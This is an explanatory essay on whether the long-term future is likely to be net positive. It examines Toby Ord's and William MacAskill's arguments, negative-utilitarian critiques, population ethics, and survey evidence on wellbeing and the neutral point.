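# Toby Ord and William MacAskill on whether the long-term future is likely to be net positive

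## What a net positive future means, and what The Precipice says about it

Toby Ord and William MacAskill are philosophers who made their names at Oxford and helped to found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do as much good as possible. Both argue for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is one of the main moral tasks of the present. They think human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent the existence of all the people who could have come later. But preventing those later lives is a loss only if, taken together, they would have been good. Ord and MacAskill expect that they would be, while their critics, especially those who prioritize reducing suffering, are less sure.

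A future is *net positive* if the good in it outweighs the bad. Extinction counts as zero, so a net positive future is better than extinction. Futures in which humanity survives can be positive or negative, ranging from billions of years of flourishing to suffering on an astronomical scale (the risk of which is called *s-risk*). Treating extinction as zero is a simplification, since wild animals would presumably outlive humanity and their lives can go well or badly too.

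### Forecast and weighing

People may disagree about whether the future is net positive because they forecast different amounts of happiness and misery, or because they disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of misery. No amount of information about the future will settle the second disagreement.

People who agree about what the future will contain can still disagree about whether it is net positive, because they weigh happiness against suffering differently. *S-risks* (2017), a Center on Long-Term Risk talk on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, gives the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. If the two are equally intense and one unit of happiness offsets one unit of suffering, happiness outweighs suffering by three to one. If it takes three units of happiness to offset one of suffering, the total is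 zero, and if it takes four, the universe is worse than an empty one. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst of the suffering will call the universe worse than empty however much happiness it contains.

A future that will probably be good can still have a negative expected value, which is the average of the possible values with each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the future has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. So a person can think the future will probably be good and still think that survival, as a gamble, is worse than extinction.

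Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use expected value, which can differ greatly from the value of a typical future. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number of them. But if the baseline is ten billion people per century for one million years, a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by a hundred. They are counting people, but the same arithmetic applies to value, so a small chance of an enormous miserable civilisation can dominate the sum just as a small chance of an enormous happy one can. Their scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives, for a civilisation that stays on Earth about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, for digital minds spread across the Milky Way. With a range that wide, whether the total is positive or negative depends mostly on what the largest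 futures would be like, and hardly at all on the next few thousand years.

In a thread that Gertler posted for Ord in March 2020, a reader asked him to suppose that a united humanity will pursue the best possible goal with probability *p* and the worst possible goal otherwise, and asked how high *p* must be for this gamble to be better than extinction. If the best outcome is worth *B* and the worst −*D*, then *p* must exceed *D*/(*B* + *D*), a condition that combines the forecast with the weighing of outcomes. The threshold is 50% for someone who thinks the worst outcome is as bad as the best is good, and about 91% for someone who thinks it is ten times as bad.

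If the long-term future is likely to be net negative, that would seriously weaken the usual case for preventing extinction. Longtermists often start from Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, and longtermists explain this by pointing to all the future people who would never live if everyone were killed. If those people's lives would be bad on balance, this consideration would instead count in favor of extinction, and it would count for more the larger the future would have been. Killing everyone would still be monstrous, and work to prevent lasting dystopias would look even more valuable.

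### Whether happy lives add value

Classical utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, with happiness and suffering measured on one scale. It implies the *total view* about creating people, on which adding a life with positive wellbeing makes the world better in proportion to that wellbeing. The *Asymmetry* is the competing view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy life is not in itself good. Suffering-focused views are a broader group, some utilitarian and some not, that give special priority to reducing suffering.

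Accepting the Asymmetry nearly settles whether the future will be net positive, regardless of what we predict will happen. In its simplest form, happy lives add no value and miserable lives subtract it, so a future with any miserable lives is net negative. A defender can soften this by letting happy lives offset miserable ones but never outweigh them, but then a future can at best be as good as extinction.

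In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues for the total view. Because he is unsure which moral theory is right, he then settles on a variant with a "low but positive critical level", as Plant (2023) reports in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. The critical level is the wellbeing a life must exceed to improve the world. If it is *c*, a life with wellbeing *w* contributes *w* − *c*. If *c* is 2, a person at 10 adds 8, while a person at 1, whose life is mildly good for them, subtracts 1. So on MacAskill's view, a future full of barely good lives could be net negative even if it contained very little suffering. Plant adds that when the critical level is low, the view is practically the same as the total view.

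MacAskill argues against the Asymmetry by asking readers to picture happy children growing up to lead rewarding lives, and to consider whether the world is at least a little better for containing them, apart from what they do for others. The suffering-focused *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* replies that, on some theories of wellbeing, untroubled contentment is as good as intense pleasure. On those theories, a life can be good through its relations to other lives, but no life has intrinsic positive value.

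Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, argues against the total view with two cases. In one, a perfected humanity with nothing left to discover unanimously decides to have no more children and dies out content. In the other, someone has a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody will ever reach, and chooses not to use it. Neither choice seems bad to Bramble, who concludes that extinction in Parfit's sense is terribly sad, and bad for the last generation, but that the people who never exist don't make it any worse. The wand is the stronger case, because a defender of the total view can say that the first ending feels acceptable because humanity has finished its work. Still, the wand case relies on intuitions about trillions of strangers, and intuitions about such large numbers are weak evidence.

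### Humanity's potential

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines existential risks as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity’s longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Ord's third category is the unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". He sorts dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them.

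Whether extinction counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "potential" means. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview published the same month, Ord explained it as the space of all the futures humanity could ever create, and the value of the best ones within reach. This definition doesn't consider how good the future would be on average. A humanity with a small chance of utopia and a large chance of hell would have enormous potential, so its extinction would be an existential catastrophe, however bad the odds. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses defining such a catastrophe as a loss of expected value instead. Under that definition, Ord would have to show that the future has positive expected value before he could call extinction an existential catastrophe.

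Maheshwari points out a related oddity in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of the book. If potential is the set of all open futures, it includes genocides and ages of mass suffering, and extinction would be bad partly because it rules those out. Maheshwari suggests counting only good futures as potential, or saying that extinction is bad because it stops humanity from fulfilling its *positive* potential. Both changes fix the definition, but neither gives a reason to expect the good futures rather than the others.

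Ord argues at length that the best future humanity could achieve is very good. Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and the Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars. Given enough time, he writes in the first chapter, humanity can end torture, oppression and disease, and even that would be "just a lower bound" on the quality of life within its reach. Nobody has found an upper bound, and people's best moments suggest how much better life could be. The final chapter returns to this theme, covering how long humanity could last, how far it could spread and how good each day could be. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he deliberately kept to modest examples there, and that the chapter shows what humanity could achieve, which is not necessarily the most likely future.

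The Precipice comes closest to a forecast in its argument from history. Before the Industrial Revolution, 19 in 20 people lived in extreme poverty; when Ord wrote, one in ten did. Literacy rose from one in ten to more than eight in ten. Life expectancy had been between 20 and 30 years since the start of farming, and it rose to 72. Ord also sees moral improvement, as societies came to recognise the rights of women, children, the poor, foreigners and minorities. He admits that progress was uneven and that it is easy to pick out the flattering parts of history. The centuries after the Agricultural Revolution, for example, brought more work, worse food and more disease. But Ord thinks the overall record puts the burden on pessimists to explain why progress should fail now, and he quotes Thomas Macaulay making the same complaint about pessimists in 1830.

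This is a decent argument that human lives have been getting better and may well continue to. It is much weaker evidence about the net value of the whole future. The figures cover only human beings, and two centuries is a short period from which to project a billion years. We can also infer little from a rising trend about the unlikely, very bad outcomes that can make the expected value negative.

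Most of Ord's optimism is conditional. He calls the future of "a responsible humanity" extraordinarily bright. In his plan, humanity would first make itself safe, then spend as long as it needs working out what a good future would be (the "long reflection"), and only then build it. In the interview, Arden Koehler asked what he would say if humanity survived but chose badly. Ord said he would call that a failure to achieve our potential, but not an existential catastrophe, because there is no sharp moment at which the potential disappears. Robert Wiblin thought a disappointment of this kind was much more likely than not. Ord answered that later generations can work on choosing a future, but only the present generation can get humanity through the present dangers.

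A disappointing future can still be net positive. A future worth 5% of the best feasible one would waste most of the achievable value but still be far better than nothing. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% and expects a surviving civilisation to reach less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

Ord discusses the Asymmetry in an appendix, but he thinks disputes about population ethics make little practical difference to his case. He argues that even people who see no loss in future generations never existing should want to spare them from living in a permanently collapsed civilisation, and that most risks of extinction are also risks of collapse. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* agrees with Ord's conclusion but argues that this step is too quick. Life after a collapse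 might be neutral or mildly good, in which case the Asymmetry gives no reason to prevent the collapse. The Asymmetry does make it urgent to prevent dystopias and s-risks, but it is much less clear that work against extinction helps with those.

### Animals and futures worse than extinction

Ord writes in *The Precipice*, "It is not that I think only humans count". In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from the book, Ord (2020) lists the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry and harms to animals in the natural world among the injustices that must end, and adds that "we can end them—if we survive". This is again a claim about what people can do. On whether they will do it, Ord offered the rapid rise of concern for animals and the environment in the interview as a sign that humanity can learn. Koehler answered that factory farming was getting worse even as more people cared about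 it. Ord pointed to rising British welfare standards and guessed that the proportion of vegetarians had gone up; Koehler said it had been "oddly flat". Ord then granted that whether people act on the moral arguments they accept is a separate challenge.

In a later comment on a paper about animals and the long-term future, Ord said that animals matter a great deal, and that he was not sure whether most of the value humanity creates will lie in human lives, animal lives or something else. He wrote that the case for protecting humanity is strongest when one thinks of humans as the only known moral agents, because without them nothing would be trying to steer the future towards what is good or just. He was "not sold" on the idea that wild animal suffering gives the biosphere negative value overall, and he denied having claimed that people should take animals to other planets.

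Ord says less about futures worse than extinction. Neither the introduction to *The Precipice* nor the first chapter's survey of where humanity might go gives a probability for them, or a rate at which happiness offsets suffering. He had argued against giving suffering extra weight in a 2013 essay. His dystopias have "little or no value", which implies that the worst of them are worth about zero. The example he gave in the interview is a world where a few people live fairly well and permanently oppress nearly everyone else, so that the average value is very small. If the oppressed majority have lives that are not worth living, the average could be far below zero. Ord's definition puts such a world in the same class as a painless extinction, since both destroy humanity's potential, but anyone who gives priority to suffering will think the oppressive world incomparably worse.

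In that later comment, Ord said his main claims were that humanity should protect its potential and then think "very long and hard" about how to fulfil it. This argument for keeping options open can hold even if the future is not good by default, but only if whoever inherits those options will probably use them well, or will at least avoid the worst ones often enough to justify the risk.

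## Ord's case against giving suffering more weight than happiness

In his essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), published seven years before *The Precipice*, Ord tried to persuade friends in effective altruism to give up the view that suffering matters more than happiness, or is all that matters. If this view were right, a future full of happy people could still be worse than extinction because of the suffering in it.

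Negative utilitarians agree with classical utilitarians that the right act is the one with the best outcome, but they rank outcomes differently. Ord distinguishes four versions:

- *Absolute*: only suffering counts.
- *Lexical*: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight. It can only break ties. (Dictionaries order words this way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.)
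- *Lexical threshold*: there is some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.
- *Weak*: enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more.

Ord also describes two positions whose holders are classical utilitarians in theory but resemble negative utilitarians in practice. "Strong practically-negative" utilitarians believe that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. "Weak practically-negative" utilitarians believe only that relieving suffering is often a more effective way to do good than promoting happiness. Ord rejects the strong position and accepts the weak one, which he calls "perfectly reasonable". He therefore accepts that people may spend most of their effort on relieving suffering, but objects to giving suffering extra weight in the theory.

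### Who has held the view, and whether they should destroy the world

Ord writes that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replies with a list of proposed counterexamples. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist counted themselves "members of the negative utilitarian family", J. W. N. Watkins called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Clark Wolf and Thomas Metzinger defended principles of minimizing suffering. Some of the people listed hold only closely related views, but enough are real supporters to refute Ord's claim.

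More importantly, Magnus Vinding points out in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022) that many philosophers who reject utilitarianism accept some asymmetry between happiness and suffering. He names Epicurus, W. D. Ross, G. E. Moore and Karl Popper among the defenders of such an asymmetry. Ord says he will attack only the asymmetry and leave the utilitarian part of negative utilitarianism alone, so the view's unpopularity is poor evidence against the part he attacks.

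Ord also repeats R. N. Smart's 1958 objection that a negative utilitarian who could destroy the world ought to do it, even violently, because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering it would prevent. Knutsson (2019) answers in *The world destruction argument* that classical utilitarians face the same objection. Suppose someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing would be slightly higher. A classical utilitarian has to call this right, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering. Both classical and negative utilitarians can reply that mass killing is very unlikely to be the best option in real life. A negative utilitarian can argue that if only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, and that even if all life on Earth ended, beings that suffer could evolve again.

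Knutsson is right that neither classical nor negative utilitarians have an obvious advantage on the killing itself. But a classical utilitarian thinks an empty world is better than ours only if the future would be bad on balance, while an absolute negative utilitarian thinks so if the future would contain any suffering. Knutsson mostly sets aside how to weigh happiness against suffering, though his own view is that positive wellbeing doesn't exist. He reports that his main feeling at what people consider the peak moments of life has been relief. Denying positive wellbeing requires him to disagree with everyone who says they have felt better than neutral, and he admits he is unsure what more he could say to them.

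### The lost utopia and the pinprick

Ord argues against absolute negative utilitarianism by imagining a utopia of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its people will be left with muzak and potatoes, Derek Parfit's picture of a life with only mild pleasures. If the one person who can prevent this is an absolute negative utilitarian, they will be indifferent, since nobody suffers either way.

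Ord extends the example to the lexical version. Someone in the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose's thorn and finds that the smell of the rose more than makes up for it. If the only way to avoid the prick were to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes, a lexical negative utilitarian would have to do so, even though everyone would be much worse off, including the person spared the prick.

Vinding objects that words like "threat" and "loss" encourage readers to imagine disappointment, which the cases rule out. He would start with no world and ask whether to create the blissful population or one whose members are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing. Choosing the untroubled population then seems much less crazy. This is a fair correction, but plenty of people would still choose bliss, and an absolute negative utilitarian must hold that bliss is in itself no better than contentment.

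Vinding responds to the rose example by arguing that a moment dominated by pain has a victim, that moment of experience itself, and that pleasure at another moment may not compensate for it. The drawback of this reply is that the person's own judgement that the rose was worth the thorn no longer settles whether the pleasure made up for the pain.

### From agony down to a pinprick and up again

Ord takes the threshold version more seriously. He attributes it to David Pearce, who wrote that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Ord has no strong intuition about whether a year of the whole world's happiness outweighs Auschwitz, and he wouldn't trust one, because people can hardly feel the difference between a million and a billion. His continuity argument is meant to get around this:

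1. Line up levels of suffering from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. A million people suffering at one level is only finitely many times as bad as a million suffering at the level below.
2. Multiply these ratios together. The product of finitely many finite numbers is finite, so a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks. With 1,000 steps and a doubling at each, the ratio would be about 10³⁰¹, which is enormous but still finite.
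3. Take away the pinpricks one at a time. Unless one of them makes an infinite difference, a million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one.
4. A happy year of life can outweigh one pinprick. So preventing the agony of a million people is worth at most some finite number of happy years. Call that number *K*.
5. Now add happiness in small steps of value. Unless its value has a ceiling, some amount of happiness will be worth more than *K* happy years, and that amount outweighs the agony.

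Anyone who believes in a threshold must therefore reject a step in the chain. Ord says they could claim that a barely noticeable increase in intensity makes suffering infinitely worse, that one extra pinprick does the same, or that there is a limit to how much value happiness can add. He finds all three claims very unintuitive, but can imagine someone accepting one "if they really needed to".

Ord's argument assumes that real numbers can represent all goods and bads, and that these numbers add up across people and intensities. On such a scale, enough small things always add up to more than one big thing. A critic has to deny this assumption, and Vinding complains that it rules out lexical thresholds from the start. Ord doesn't defend it, but he could restate the first half of the argument without numbers. He could assume that for any case of suffering, it would be at least as bad for some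 larger group of people to each suffer very slightly less. Repeating that comparison enough times implies that even agony is no worse than some vast number of pinpricks. A critic who rejects real numbers would still have to say where these comparisons go wrong.

One answer is that the threshold is vague. Knutsson compares it to baldness. Some people are bald and others aren't, and nobody needs to name the single hair that makes the difference. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, describes a version with degrees of truth. Suppose it is true only to degree 0.01 that a given level of suffering is worse than any amount of the level just below. If these degrees add up, the claim is true to degree 0.05 for levels five apart and fully true for levels a hundred apart. This version avoids the sharp break, but anyone who holds it must give up definite answers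 about a wide range of serious pains.

Other defenders accept a sharp break. Vinding cites Justin Klocksiem, who puts one between discomfort and "genuine pain", and points out that even ordinary hedonists accept a sharp break at zero, since they think no number of neutral experiences is as bad as one slightly unpleasant one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, shows a drawback of this view by comparing two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss, and one person then feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below the severe level. A believer in a sharp threshold has to prefer the century of pain. Vinding discusses this case in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* and replies that, if Klocksiem is right, the second outcome contains only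 mild discomfort. That helps someone who puts the threshold very low, but not someone who puts it at torture, because the pains just below torture aren't mild.

Knutsson also considers a ceiling on the value of happiness. If all the happiness in the world can never be worth more than a million units, it can make up for suffering worth 500,000 units but never for suffering worth two million. This view is coherent, but it implies that a big enough future is negative even if miserable lives are rare, because as civilisation grows, extra happy lives add less and less value while the suffering keeps adding up.

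### An hour of torture and a tortured life

In *Pessimism about the Future* (2022), Roger Crisp imagines an asteroid that would instantly end all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. Most people think the collision would be bad overall, but Crisp argues that it is at least as reasonable to think it would be good. His argument requires only the claim that no amount of pleasure, knowledge, friendship or beauty can make up for one hour of severe torture by electric shock. The future will almost certainly contain such hours, so a pessimist who accepts this claim hardly needs to predict what else it will contain.

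Like Knutsson, Crisp answers the continuity argument by analogy with baldness. He also discusses a harder problem, in which the hour of torture is split into 3,600 separate seconds scattered across an extremely long and happy life. Choosing death over that life seems a clear mistake, even though the torture still totals an hour. Crisp replies that people may underrate how bad the scattered seconds are, or that the dread and humiliation of torture exist only over a stretch of time. He adds that most people who judge these cases have never been tortured, and that even those who have known terrible pain may be unable to recall it.

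A utilitarian who accepts Crisp's threshold should apparently let the asteroid hit. Crisp goes further and considers whether pessimists should build probes to eliminate suffering life elsewhere in the universe, though he doesn't advocate it. He writes in the paper's abstract that pessimists may agree with optimists that life on Earth should survive, "but for quite different reasons". He claims only that pessimism is no less reasonable than optimism. He says the same about optimism based on the opposite threshold, where an experience is so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering. This makes pessimism harder to dismiss, but doesn't give optimists a reason to adopt it.

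Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold from principles that many people would accept before seeing where they lead. He has two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives (ten billion, say) is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many good lives we add to the world, the result is worse than adding nobody if we also add enough lives that are not worth living.

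He also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that adding the same people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of barely bad lives. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times *k* barely bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. So one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. By the second premise, enough barely bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, so a single tortured life can also outweigh any number of good ones.

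Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and he thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable. A defender could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life that bad, or say that it takes ten billion tortured lives to cross it. But Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. To keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, each person's chance of living one would have to be under one in 10¹⁸.

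Rejecting a premise also has unwelcome implications. A classical utilitarian will reject the first and say that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Someone who rejects the second has to say that some lives are good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones. Nebel develops a theory of this type in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, so thresholds can also support optimism.

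Vinding replies, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, that the threshold need not make extinction desirable. The threshold compares miserable lives only with happy ones, so someone who accepts it can still oppose extinction because they consider killing a serious evil or expect humanity to abolish suffering among animals. These reasons are strongest against extinction that is violent or leaves animals behind. If all sentient life ended peacefully and permanently, someone who accepts the threshold would struggle to explain why that was worse than a future with even one tortured life.

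### Measuring happiness and suffering on one scale

Ord doubts that the weak version makes sense. Saying that suffering counts twice as much as happiness requires a unit of each, and he can think of only two candidates. If the unit is moral importance, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition, so the view is just classical utilitarianism. If the unit is how much something adds to or takes from a person's wellbeing, the view is coherent, but his last argument counts against it.

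Vinding suggests a third candidate, felt intensity. One can then say that suffering is worse than equally intense happiness is good. Knutsson gives an example in which the unit is the smallest difference a person can notice. Both add that classical utilitarians have the same problem, because giving happiness and suffering equal weight also requires a common scale. Knutsson tends to agree with Ord that it is unclear how the two could share one.

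If happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, a classical utilitarian has to define the units so that one unit of happiness balances one unit of suffering. That makes equal weight true by definition, but it doesn't settle how much bliss it takes to make up for an hour of agony.

### Worse for everyone

Ord aims his main argument at every version of negative utilitarianism. People constantly accept some discomfort for something they enjoy. They go to the gym, sprint for a bus to reach the theatre, or stay hungry to see the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, with both measured by their effect on wellbeing, so that everyone gains 5. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, the moral value of the trade is 10 − 5*w*, which is negative whenever *w* is above 2. At *w* = 10 it is −40. The negative utilitarian must then call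 the trade wrong, and even think people ought to prevent it, although it makes everyone better off.

Knutsson answers that the everyday examples are poor ones. Exercise prevents ill health, and leaving a film early causes frustration, so the people in these examples may be accepting some suffering to avoid more. His cleaner example is someone who lets a medical company make them ill for a day and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks negative utilitarians would be sensible to call that unwise.

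He also describes two positions that avoid the argument. One is that nothing has value *for* an individual, which is a lot to give up. The other is that suffering counts for more than happiness both morally and for the person who feels it. This avoids the argument only if the moral weight is no greater than the personal weight. If the two weights are the same, the negative utilitarian adds up wellbeing just as a classical utilitarian does, and disagrees only about how much wellbeing a given pain takes away.

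Respect for people's own choices can also count against the classical utilitarian view because, as Vinding points out, people may refuse trades that a classical utilitarian thinks they should accept. In his reply to Gustafsson, he cites an informal survey of 99 people, about 45% of whom said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The survey is weak evidence about people in general, but it shows that Ord can't assume everyone's preferences match the classical exchange rate between suffering and happiness.

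A bigger limitation is that Ord's argument concerns trades within a single life, whereas in the long-term future some beings will suffer and others will be happy. Popper, whose remarks Ord treats as the main origin of negative utilitarianism, objected especially to outweighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Someone could let people make any trades they like within their own lives and still deny that one person's bliss makes up for another's torture. Mogensen's threshold is consistent with this position because it compares whole lives after taking account of the good and bad in each. The worse-for-everyone argument doesn't apply to it, so Ord would have to rely on the continuity argument.

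Ord suspects that much of the appeal of negative utilitarianism comes from other intuitions, such as that we should help the worst off first. To test this, he asks whether readers would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers to help the wretched person, or even becomes much less sure that preventing suffering should come first, is probably moved at least partly by concern for the worst off. Vinding replies that readers will imagine the happiness relieving the wretched person's misery. He instead proposes a choice between sparing the fortunate person *extreme* suffering and giving wretched people pleasures that relieve nothing, and expects most people would prevent the suffering. The two tests may show that people have both intuitions.

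### The average life

Someone who accepts all of Ord's arguments can still expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness. Ord comes closest to answering this person when he discusses practical implications. He argues that if human lives are bad on average, then other things being equal it would be good if people were murdered or if one's mother died, and the best healthcare system would be the one that saved the fewest lives.

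Knutsson replies that death can be bad for people because it wrecks their plans, and Vinding notes that classical utilitarians face the same conclusion about anyone whose remaining years will be bad on balance. A simpler objection to Ord's argument is that most lives may in fact contain more suffering than happiness, however unwelcome that would be.

Ord gives his own answer in one sentence, saying that there are 7 billion people in the world and "it appears to me" that the average life has a non-negligible amount of positive wellbeing. He cites no survey or measurement. Vinding objects that this leaves out animals, which vastly outnumber humans and in his view generally fare much worse. Even if Ord is right about people alive in 2013, they are a small sample from which to judge everyone who might ever live. Nine years later, MacAskill looked for better evidence in *What We Owe the Future*.

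## MacAskill's argument from present lives and human motives

In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill considers whether the lives of people and animals are good now before turning to the far future. He thinks most people have lives worth living and that animals fare much worse. He bases his forecast on people's motives rather than on projecting present welfare forward. He claims that people sometimes produce good things for their own sake but rarely do this with bad things.

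### How many people have lives worth living

Surveys of life satisfaction often ask people to place their lives on a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, with the worst possible life for them at the bottom and the best at the top. To estimate how many people have lives that are bad for them, we also need the *neutral point*, the step at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. MacAskill found only two small studies of where this point lies. People in Ghana and Kenya put it at about 0.6, and a British study put it between 1 and 2. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, about 5% of the world's population rate their lives at 0 or 1, and another 5% at 2. MacAskill tentatively suggests that about 10% of people have lives below neutral.

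MacAskill acknowledges in his notes that this evidence is shaky. The British study had about 70 participants, and interviews with ten people suggested that some had misunderstood the question. About half gave answers implying that every step on the ladder is above neutral, while a sizeable minority treated life on the bottom step as infinitely bad.

Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates, which average 2.82:

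| What the researchers asked | Respondents | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| At what point is life worse than dying? | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When is life no longer worth living? | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Comparing policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| At what level would you rather be alive than dead? | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
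| Comparing policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| Where do satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance? | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
| What level is minimally acceptable for an extra year of life? | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

Six of the eight estimates of the neutral point are below 3. People answer the ladder question in whole steps, so the same tenth of humanity falls below any neutral point between 2 and 3. These six estimates therefore either support MacAskill's figure or lower it.

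The other two would overturn it. *Global life satisfaction distribution* (Grilo 2022) puts the world's average life satisfaction at 5.14, so a neutral point of 5.3 would mean that about half of humanity has a life worse than nothing. Grilo assumes a neutral point of 0.949 and estimates that 6.37% of people fall below it. That share is probably too high for that neutral point, because his formula for the spread of answers divides by 0.95 instead of the usual 1.96.

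Dupret and Plant don't think anyone knows which question is the right one. A neutral point of 0 would mean that even a life of constant agony couldn't be bad. A neutral point of 5 has a clear rationale, since it is where people are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but it implies that extending the lives of a great many people would be bad for them. Dupret and Plant suggest the answer may depend on what wellbeing is. If it is happiness, the neutral point is where someone is, on average, neither happy nor unhappy, which people may equate with a life satisfaction of only about 2. If it is satisfaction with one's life, people may be entitled to set the point for themselves. The questions that compare living with dying or not existing seem the most relevant to MacAskill's argument, and they mostly yield a low neutral point. But people may prefer life to death for reasons that don't show their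 lives are good for them, such as the fear of dying or the needs of their children.

### Skipped hours and direct questions

The psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene used a method that doesn't rely on a ladder scale. At random times, they asked people what they were doing, how long it would last, and whether they would skip to the end if doing so had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for example, could skip to drinking it. MacAskill, as quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip*, says this unpublished study sampled 8,500 people, who would have skipped 40% of their lives. He says their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and that the bad outweighed the good for more than a tenth of them.

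The average participant's good experiences therefore outweighed the bad, though not by a huge margin. If the bad experiences were about 1.7 times as bad as the method assumes, they would cancel out the good ones. The sample was also wealthier and better educated than the population, and it didn't represent prisoners or homeless people.

People may skip things out of impatience. Someone might enjoy the drive to a theme park and still skip it because the park will be better. MacAskill replies that a smaller study, which asked people to look back over their day, found a similar amount of skipping, and that impatience shouldn't affect judgements about what is already over. He adds that happier people skip less, whereas pure impatience would make everyone skip about equally. These are good reasons to think impatience isn't the whole explanation. If it plays a part, the larger study makes people's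 lives look worse than they are.

When asked directly in other surveys, 40% of American respondents said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 44% said the two were about even, and 16% said there was more suffering. Nine percent wished they had never been born. Answers in India were similar.

These numbers support MacAskill less than they seem to, because his critical level is slightly above neutral. If only happiness and suffering matter, and the two balance exactly for the 44% who answered "about even", then 60% of American lives fall below any positive critical level. "About even" is probably too coarse an answer to support that conclusion, but the responses do show that a small change in the population ethics could reclassify many people.

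MacAskill leaves some favorable evidence out of his argument. In one large survey, 74% of respondents reported more positive than negative feelings the day before, and only 18% reported the reverse. He objects in his notes that the researchers counted answers without regard to intensity, so smiling or laughing could cancel out depression.

The evidence makes it fairly likely that most people's lives are better than not existing, at least in their own judgment. The evidence is less clear on whether lives are improving, which matters more for a forecast. Economists still dispute whether people become happier as their countries grow richer. MacAskill's notes mention a study in which Himba people living as semi-nomadic herders reported higher life satisfaction than a matched British sample. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, points out that happiness in the United States has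 changed little since 1972. The gains in income and health that Ord cites may have added less wellbeing than expected.

### Animals, and goods other than wellbeing

MacAskill calls his overall assessment of animals' lives "fairly pessimistic", and Persson and Savulescu (2024) share this view in *On the prospects of longtermism*. In his notes, MacAskill reports that American slaughterhouses scalded 440,000 chickens alive in 2019, and infers that millions probably die this way each year worldwide. Hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks farmed chickens have good lives. Bailey Norwood is a rare exception, and his co-author on a book about the subject disagrees with him.

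Even if wild animals' lives are slightly positive, MacAskill thinks they are very unlikely to be good enough to exceed the critical level, so on his theory the existence of most wild animals would be bad.

How much this changes the total depends on how much each animal counts. In the notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill considers weighting animals by their number of neurons, but only for vertebrates. He writes that if invertebrates were included, our attention should go entirely to nematodes, which are tiny roundworms. Surveys can't settle whether that conclusion is correct or the measure is wrong.

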